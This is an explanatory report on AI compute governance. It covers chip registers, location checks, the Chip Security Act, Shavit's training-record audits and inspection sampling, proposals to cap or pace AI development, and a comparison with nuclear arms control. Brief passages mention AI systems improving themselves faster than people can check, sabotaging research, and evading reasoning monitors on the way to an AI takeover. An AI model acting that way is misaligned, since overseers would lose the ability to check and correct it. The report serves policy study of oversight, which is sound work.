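| Count | Trade and customs data | Governments | Usable now |
| Count | Register of chips | Chipmakers with a government or international body | Near-term |
| Count | Power and heat data | Utilities and governments | Usable now for finding large sites |
| Locate | Signal-delay checks | Chipmakers or governments | Near-term in software |
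| Learn use | Billing and usage records | Cloud providers | Usable now |
| Learn use | Customer identity checks | Cloud providers | Near-term |
| Learn use | Visits to data centres | Regulators or international inspectors | Usable now |
| Learn use | Proof of how a model was trained | Developers and inspectors | Needs research |
| Learn use | Meters and limits inside chips | Chip designers and a licensing body | Needs research |

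### Counting the chips

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training when Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that a group of governments monitor them. Monitors could film the key machines and count the wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. If any went missing on the way to a finished product, the last company to hold them would be responsible. A register would link each finished chip's serial number to its owner, who would report any resale or loss. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposed adding customer checks so that the records also cover the people using the chips.

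A new register would miss the chips that companies have already sold, about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the world's AI compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, these chips will make up only about 6% of the total after two years, but 100,000 of them could still perform 10^26 FLOP in a month. Customs data can help trace them. For example, a sudden rise in chip imports to a country with few data centres suggests that smugglers are routing them through it to another country.

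Governments can also look for undeclared sites by the heat they give off in infrared images and by their electricity use. A site's power supply limits how much computation it can do. Eight H100s use 10 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt site can run at most 80,000 of them, even if it uses no power for cooling. At the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama, those chips would need about 36 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so officials need to know which chips a site uses to work out its limit.

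### Locating them

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so:

distance in km ≤ 300 × (round-trip time in milliseconds) / 2

If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Busy networks also delay replies, so a slow reply doesn't prove that someone has moved the chip. The operator therefore needs landmarks near all the places where chips are supposed to be. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and would cost under $1 million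 over several years.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of this method on H100s. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* (Tom's Hardware).

An owner could cheat by extracting the key and installing it in a computer close to the landmark, or by disconnecting the chip. A missing response would therefore have to trigger an inspection. Location checks also don't identify the user, so they wouldn't detect a Chinese developer who rents the chip remotely.

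### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which eight lawmakers introduced in the House in May 2025 to deal with smuggling into China, would make such checks compulsory (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). A House committee passed a version in March 2026, which Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, one that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. Commerce could choose location signals, on-site audits or other methods. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which would give owners time to move things before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, but Commerce could fix the problem by requiring surprise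 visits.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a cautious draft that excludes consumer hardware, forbids features that could disable a chip without due process, and leaves more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later study.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him they were feasible. In *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026), he recalls its representatives' reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. But the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that location checks in software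 are "technically feasible to develop". It also reports that trade associations want the technology tested on a global scale before any mandate. The remaining dispute seems to be mostly over whether the method will work reliably on millions of chips.

Nvidia expanded its export-control programmes on 30 November, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress (Dille, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out Nvidia's chips will have to install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips for American government audits. Huang acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

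On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, backed adding the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a description of this as "a significant endorsement". Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, but as of 4 December lawmakers had not released the final text and none of the three had been enacted.

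### Checks by cloud providers

To learn how chips are being used, a regulator could start with the records that cloud providers already keep for billing. In one test that Ansari reports, software used data such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Software this accurate would still raise mostly false alarms if few jobs were training runs. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are training runs and the software misclassifies 5% of them and 5% of the other jobs, it will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well the method works when customers try to disguise what they are doing.

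Identity checks on large customers could also cover who owns them and what they want the chips for. The provider could then keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and flag anyone nearing a set limit, without looking at the customer's code. Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at Meta's efficiency, so a customer approaching it would stand out.

A customer who wants to avoid being reported can split the work among several providers. Ansari cites an analysis which found that training the language model BLOOM, which took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory have been hidden as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Providers could detect this only by comparing their records. Developers who own their chips have no provider to report on them.

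### Inspections and hardware that reports

Inspectors can already visit a data centre, check the chips' serial numbers against a register and see how the chips are connected. They can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it, so they also need technical evidence.

Traffic between chips can help show how they are used, because chips have to exchange a lot of data during training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps, devices that read this traffic and compare it with the work the owner has declared. Both sides of an agreement would examine the devices before installing them. Some versions could be added to existing chips. Nobody has yet shown that a tap can reliably confirm that a cluster ran only the declared work.

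The chips could also report how they are used. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and an owner could probably falsify the readings. H100s also have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can sign a statement about the code it has run. At the time of Ansari's review, this did not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, such as training a leading model, which takes thousands.

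More ambitious designs would let chips enforce limits as well. In one, about 10,000 security circuits on each chip would stop essential functions when a licence ran out. Together, the circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Another design would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed. No one has built a working version of either for this purpose and tested it against attacks.

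Owners would have years to tamper with such circuits. Ansari argues that the hardware only has to be secure enough that breaking it would cost a company more than obeying the rules. A state could defeat the protection on single chips in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be impractical and would leave traces for inspectors to find. A flaw that a state secretly inserted at the factory would be more dangerous, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

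### Shavit's training records

Shavit's scheme uses the contents of a chip's memory as evidence. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds part of the weights and keeps updating them. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, software built into the chip would pause the work and copy those weights to the owner's storage. The timing would be random so that the owner couldn't swap in harmless weights just before each copy was made. The software would also calculate a hash of the copy, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy, and the chip would keep the hash where its owner couldn't change it.

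The developer keeps a training record for every model, containing the settings, the random starting weights, the data in the order it was used, and full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer must provide the matching weights and the record of the training that produced them.

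The inspectors then have to find out whether the record is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they repeat short pieces of it. They start from one saved copy of the weights, train on the data listed in the record, and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy. They can't expect an exact match because small differences between machines add up. If Meta's saved copies had divided the training of Llama 3.1 405B into 1,000 intervals, repeating 22 of them would take about 24 days on 1,000 H100s. If a tenth of the intervals were fake, the inspectors would have a 90% chance of choosing at least one fake.

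The checks run on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides accept and that has no outside connection. The developer loads the record there, and the cluster compares it with hashes submitted earlier. The cluster can then add up the FLOP, search the data for forbidden material or test the finished model, and show the inspectors only whether the developer followed the rules.

The weakest part is the test for forged records. Researchers have fooled earlier versions of it, and in 2023 Shavit left finding a provably secure and efficient method to future work. One safeguard would be to make developers commit to their data before training, when they can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its data during training. The gap is more serious now than in 2023 because developers get much of their progress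 from reinforcement learning.

Baker and colleagues add that even perfect verification would prove only that a developer had followed a technical rule, not that the rule made anyone safer.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a share p of the chips is non-compliant and inspectors examine n at random, each choice misses with probability 1 − p, and the violator escapes only if all n miss. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

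1 − (1 − p)^n

| Non-compliant share (p) | Inspections for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 23,025 | 46,050 |

Suppose a country has 1 million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. Inspecting 230 chips at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. If the country hid the same 10,000 among 10 million chips, inspectors would need to check 2,302 for the same chance.

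The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every non-compliant chip they inspect. In Shavit's scheme, they can't recognise one that took no snapshot during the run. With a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of chips would take at least one over 30 days (1 − e^−3), so the number of inspections needed rises by about 5%.

Shavit applied the method to the whole world, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of 10^25 FLOP over 30 days would occupy about 1,300 of them at full speed, or 0.013%. To have a 90% chance of catching it within a month, inspectors would need to check nearly 19,000 chips a month, or about 232,000 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

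Shavit assumes a stock of chips equivalent to 30 million H100s, about one and a half times the real total at the end of 2025, so the estimate is realistic for now. As the stock grows, inspectors will have to check more chips to enforce the same limit. Enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP would take only about a tenth as many inspections. The figures apply only to developers who reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a training run crosses the limit is not evidence of a violation.

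### Finding what the owner has not declared

Baker and colleagues separate the problem of finding chips that are missing from the register from the problem of accounting for all the work that known chips do. Random inspections can't solve the first problem, and keeping a register doesn't solve the second.

Inspectors can compare the work an owner declares with the capacity of its known chips. At Meta's efficiency, 16,000 H100s can perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If the owner's records account for only 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, then 5 × 10^24 FLOP is unaccounted for, which is half the EU threshold. Idle chips or inefficient software could explain the gap, and power meters would help to show whether the chips were running.

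People may be more useful than devices for finding hidden chips. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance on its own, so a state that defeated one would still have to get past the others. The three layers that rely on people could start soon with little preparation. Nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A state could probably circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

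Intelligence agencies and satellites do not need the other country's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates such methods from those that require access to a site or special rules for hardware. A state can block inspections by refusing access, although its refusal would be a reason for suspicion.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't yet verify rules on computation in data centres but could after about five years of serious effort. States would need to install special-purpose devices in data centres and build a shared one whose hardware both sides had checked. This timeline is somewhat shorter than the ones Ansari cites for controls built into chips, perhaps because some external devices could be added to chips already in use.

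### Training spread across sites and mixed with inference

Developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange updates so often. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer. During the training of INTELLECT-1, the groups exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. According to Ansari, startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on as much text as Llama 3.1 405B would take about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. It is unclear whether these methods can be used to train frontier models. Harack and colleagues are cautiously optimistic even though they assume that they can, which makes their optimism more convincing.

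Splitting a training run across sites makes each site smaller and harder to see from outside, and makes it harder for any one cloud provider to recognise the run. Splitting matters less to Shavit's scheme, which samples chips from a register wherever they are. The scheme works less well if many owners each contribute a few chips and inspectors audit only one owner. Inspectors would then have to sample the whole country's stock, or even the world's, as if it had a single owner.

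A developer can also hide training among the chips that serve its customers. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks. This involves the same kind of computation as answering users, so power readings and traffic patterns may not distinguish the two. Snapshots would show which model a chip was running, which would let inspectors check whether the developer had declared it, but they would not show whether the developer was using that model's answers to train another one.

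### Secrets, privacy and the power to switch chips off

Armed forces and intelligence agencies will not want foreigners examining their computers. Shavit's scheme partly allows for this by letting chips in an isolated data centre store the hashes themselves without sending anything out. The owner can also remove the storage from a selected server and take the rest to a neutral site for inspection. Exempting military data centres would be simpler, but a state could then move its forbidden training into them. Harack and colleagues expect that, even after five years of work, states will be able to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent.

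Companies have similar worries about their models and data. A network tap that reads all the traffic between chips would be a valuable target for spies. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. The trusted cluster is designed to do this by reporting only whether a developer complied. Ansari, however, sees an unavoidable trade-off, because hiding more from inspectors leaves them with weaker evidence. To protect ordinary users, Baker and colleagues would monitor only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

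Monitoring hardware is more dangerous if it can also stop a chip. A government that controlled the licences could shut down a rival's data centres in a trade dispute or punish a company it disliked. The United States would probably hold most of this power, and countries that import chips would resist that. Some researchers propose requiring a group of governments to approve certain actions, unanimously or by majority, but Ansari knows of no detailed design that anyone has put into practice.

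Each side would also need to trust the devices. Publishing their designs would let engineers in every country look for hidden weaknesses, but it would not prove that the factory had followed them. Baker and colleagues list checking a finished chip against its design among the unsolved problems.

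## Proposals to cap or slow AI through compute

The laws now in force let developers train models of any size, as long as they meet their legal duties. In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed limits that would make developers stop or slow down. Many of these groups fear that AI systems will soon do AI research well enough to improve themselves faster than people can check the results. The proposals differ in what they limit: the size of a training run, the share of a company's compute that goes into building stronger models, how well a model predicts text, or how soon a new model may help build the next one.

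### The MIRI agreement

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the AI race as a coordination problem, because nobody wants machines that go rogue but more capable AI has benefits.

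| Training run or cluster | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

The ban starts at a hundredth of California's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the agreement would forbid a similar training run. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times the limit. Even Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would require approval. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

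MIRI explained these numbers in a post on LessWrong. It would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It also expected one or two years to pass before any agreement took effect, by which time better algorithms would make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable. MIRI is open to negotiators changing the exact figures.

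The limit of 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is meant to keep unmonitored clusters too weak for a banned training run. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s running at full 16-bit speed would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama, they would need about five years, but they could pass 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. Their owner could therefore carry out a run that requires approval without telling anyone. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters this small.

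### Why the agreement also restricts research

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, matching the result of a 10^24 FLOP run would take 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could complete that run in about seven months, and eventually consumer computers would be enough.

The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Besides the steady gains, they worry about sudden ones, such as the transformer, which by one estimate cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, and about entirely different approaches that might need little compute. Inspectors would permit only approved methods in monitored training runs, and coalition members would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence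 to detect banned research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

That estimate includes only people, but AI systems now do some of this work. Anyone with a copy of a model that is good at AI research could use it to look for better algorithms on a small private cluster. MIRI recognised that research restrictions would be harder to verify if such models spread widely, which is one of its reasons for wanting to stop early.

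### The Pause Button paper

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting training runs above a set size worldwide. They take their example figures from earlier regulatory proposals, using 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling for a training run and 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster's capacity. A cluster with that capacity would have about 100,000 H100s and could reach 10^25 FLOP in three days. A regulator who watched only clusters of that size would miss many developers who could exceed the ceiling with smaller ones.

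They chose to limit compute because evaluations can't test for dangers nobody has thought of. But they would use evaluations to adjust the limit. Whenever a developer used less compute to match an earlier model's results on a broad set of tests, the regulator could lower the limit.

Much of the enforcement would take place in the hardware. Under offline licensing, each chip could perform a set number of FLOP, then would stop or slow down until its owner obtained a new licence. A regulator could pause training by refusing renewals, even in a data centre with no internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can activate later. A version of offline licensing in firmware, the software built into a chip, might be ready within a year, but a well-funded developer could tamper with it. Stronger versions would need years of research.

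A budget for each chip doesn't limit a whole training run, because a developer can split the work among many chips that each stay within their budget. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest having each chip issue a receipt for its calculations and pass it on with the results. Adding up the receipts would give the total FLOP used to produce the finished model. They also consider limiting how many chips can exchange data quickly, but doubt this will work for long. Google DeepMind has shown that developers can train across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the communication speed they used to need.

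### If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP is a serious problem for any cap near that level. Developers could keep improving frontier models without exceeding the cap. Regulators who monitored only sites able to reach 10^26 FLOP in a reasonable time would also miss clusters large enough to train a leading model.

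The table gives the smallest cluster that could reach each cap in six months. The assumptions are Meta's efficiency, MIRI's figure of about $31,000 per chip, and power use of 10 kilowatts for every eight chips.

| Cap | H100s needed | Cost of chips | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 | $500 million | 20 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,600 | $50 million | 2 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 160 | $5 million | 200 kilowatts |
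| 10^23 FLOP | 16 | $500,000 | 20 kilowatts |

A 20-megawatt site is hard to hide, but a 200-kilowatt site uses little more power than the training of BLOOM, which Ansari gives as an example of a run that is difficult to spot. Lowering the cap from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP also extends it to universities, startups and ordinary companies that can afford $5 million of chips. The five largest owners hold about 71% of the world's AI compute, leaving nearly 6 million H100-equivalents with everyone else. If those were in clusters averaging 1,000, inspectors would have about 6,000 more sites to cover.

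MIRI accepts this consequence. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to find the chips already in use, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, regardless of how many are monitored. This answers the objection as long as the research ban holds, but if the ban fails, no fixed cap is low enough. A commenter on MIRI's post thought that 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in 27 hours, might be enough for superintelligence. The commenter added that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit that low.

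The final training run also uses only a small part of the compute that a leading laboratory devotes to research. A limit on all of this research would constrain the laboratory even if every run stayed small, but it would not stop an outsider with 1,600 chips from using methods that others had already discovered.

### Limiting the share of compute used for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes limiting the compute that AI companies use for "capabilities R&D". Companies would shift compute from this work to serving customers and to safety work. Capabilities R&D includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing training data, training stronger models, and running models internally to help with any of these. It also includes work that improves both safety and capabilities.

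Each company would first log everything its chips do. Each entry would record the type of work, who ran it, the kind of chip and the hours used. Research entries would also reference the code and datasets, and inference entries would include the model's name and whether its output feeds into training. If an AI agent started a job, the log would identify the agent.

The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and, with a mixture of AI and human reviewers, sort the jobs into capabilities and other work. It would also estimate how much compute was idle. The result might look like this before and after a slowdown:

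| Use of compute | No slowdown | Example slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D, including customer inference later used in training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its likely errors and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would first include it in the safety framework that California requires, then move it to financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real penalties.

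They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic audit. It might run experiments on undeclared outside compute or label capabilities research as something else. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities R&D could be using as much as 21%.

Deciding what counts as capabilities research is the hardest part of limiting it, since safety researchers and product teams often make discoveries that improve models generally. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities R&D than miss useful capabilities work, but would exempt activities that use very little compute. An earlier AI Futures proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland,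 Halstead and colleagues, 2026), largely avoids the problem. It would require companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and outputs they publish. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, and a company has little reason to hide valuable capabilities research in work that its rivals can read.

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, and research driven by AI about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These are shares of research compute, so they don't show how far the company is from a cap on its total compute. The 6% is close to the proportion in Dean and Larsen's first example, where other R&D takes 4 of every 70 units of research. Anthropic's *Measurements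 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, with access similar to its own risk assessment teams'. That would be an early test of whether the audit is practical.

### How much time a 15% cap would gain

Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15% cap on capabilities R&D from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly produce much more capable successors. They call the estimate rough, but two simple calculations that are not from their work suggest it is the right order of magnitude.

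The first uses a formula from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, who took it from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Cutting capabilities R&D from 66% to 15% of a company's compute multiplies the second term by (15/66)^0.45, or about 0.51, so a year's progress would take about two years. Progress would be slower still if AI systems did much of the labour, because they run on the same restricted compute.

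The second calculation estimates how far the cap would set back the company's research compute. Anthropic's spending on compute rises about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI. If its total compute grew as fast, 15% of it would match the original 66% in absolute terms after about 13 months, which is the length of the setback. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold the amount of research compute steady. Both results depend on the starting share of 66%, which is only an example. Starting from 50%, roughly Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's R&D share in 2025, the setback would be ten months.

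Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it to establish a more durable policy, such as MIRI's agreement or the AI Futures Project's international plan. Tadepalli's work gives some support to restricting research compute in particular. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the extra compute that Anthropic would have bought for its faster researchers.

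### A shared limit on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers limit pretraining loss rather than pretraining compute. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is lower when a model predicts text better, and Pachocki argues that better prediction is the source of most surprising new abilities. A loss limit also accounts for better algorithms. If a developer halves the compute needed for a model, a fixed FLOP cap would let it train a stronger one, but a loss limit would not. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, for this reason, considers loss a much better basis for slowing development than compute alone.

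*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to cross a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they reach a specific safety milestone. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. On OpenAI's scale, where more capable models score lower, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Major new abilities in mathematics and hacking appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. Developers may have little time to agree, because at the recent rate that Cotra and Denain found, OpenAI would get from 0.76, the score of one of its models, to 0.7 in less than five months.

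Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss measures the model before reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a cap would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

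Losses are also hard to compare across companies' models. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.71. Testing every model on the same text and dividing total loss by the number of characters would remove most of this difference.

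Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical, very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, and since −log(0) is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite and the model would appear to be far from the limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler ones might require them to read the training code or briefly retrain the model to reveal what it can do.

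Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry more about an overhang, a store of unused improvements that a company could apply all at once if it broke the agreement or the limit ended. Someone could also steal the improvements and use them elsewhere. They would therefore limit research on pre-training algorithms as well. Compute reallocation creates a separate overhang, because a company can switch its chips back to research.

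Enforcing a loss limit still depends on monitoring compute. An auditor can measure a model's loss only if the company discloses the model, so someone has to check that no large training run is missing from the records.

### Waiting before a stronger model builds the next one

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

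Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every four months. If it had to wait 90 days before using each new model for research, its researchers would use the previous model for three of every four months. This would slow the feedback from one generation to the next and give evaluators time to find out whether the new model sabotages research. A 14-day wait would make little difference to the pace. Lifland and colleagues suggest a wait of about nine months, which would keep AI-driven research more than two generations behind in this example.

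A waiting period doesn't limit training runs or research by people and older models, so it burdens companies less than the other proposals. Enforcing it requires knowing which model did which work. Dean and Larsen's logs would show this, since they record the model used for internal inference and any research jobs it started.

### Costs, lost benefits and state power

Reallocating compute would be costly, but developers could recover part of the cost. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to You. If it divided its compute as in Dean and Larsen's first example, a 15% cap would move about $5 billion worth of compute per quarter out of capabilities R&D. Anthropic could sell much of that compute to customers, who would get more AI for their money but wait longer for better models.

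MIRI's agreement has far greater drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that it would hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and forgo useful AI. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits in fields such as medicine and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more than governments tolerate from any other technology. That argument is persuasive if one accepts a figure near 10% and thinks a halt would remove most of the risk. Amodei accepts that the risk is serious but believes companies can build AI safely if they slow down.

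In 2025, Scher and colleagues called for a worldwide agreement because they thought a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. That would reduce how much of its lead the United States lost, but Chinese developers also do their own research and would continue it.

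The agreement would also let governments track researchers, inspect private computers and forbid some scientific work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, and propose narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a group of one to ten people might be the first to control a superintelligence and so gain almost unlimited power. This argument does little to persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near, since the surveillance would begin at once. Company audits require much less state power, but they don't cover the small and hidden clusters that MIRI's limit of 16 chips is meant to catch.

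Delaying controls could make them more intrusive. MIRI's plan focuses on training because Scher and colleagues assumed that no existing model could cause a catastrophe. Once such a model exists, they write, governments would also have to control inference, and far more people run models than train them.

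## What nuclear arms control limits, and how chips compare

A worldwide limit on compute would need inspectors, suppliers who refuse to sell to violators, and some reason for countries without large AI companies to join. Nuclear arms control has had all three for decades, so people who want to limit compute often use it as a model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium".

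### The parts of the nuclear system

Nuclear arms control consists of several arrangements that bind different states and limit different things. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise to accept inspections and never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with help from other members, and the five powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty does not cap the size of the five powers' arsenals.

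The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections, which it calls safeguards. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the agency tracks uranium and plutonium because getting them is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. If the agency can't confirm that a state is complying, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, but other governments decide how to respond.

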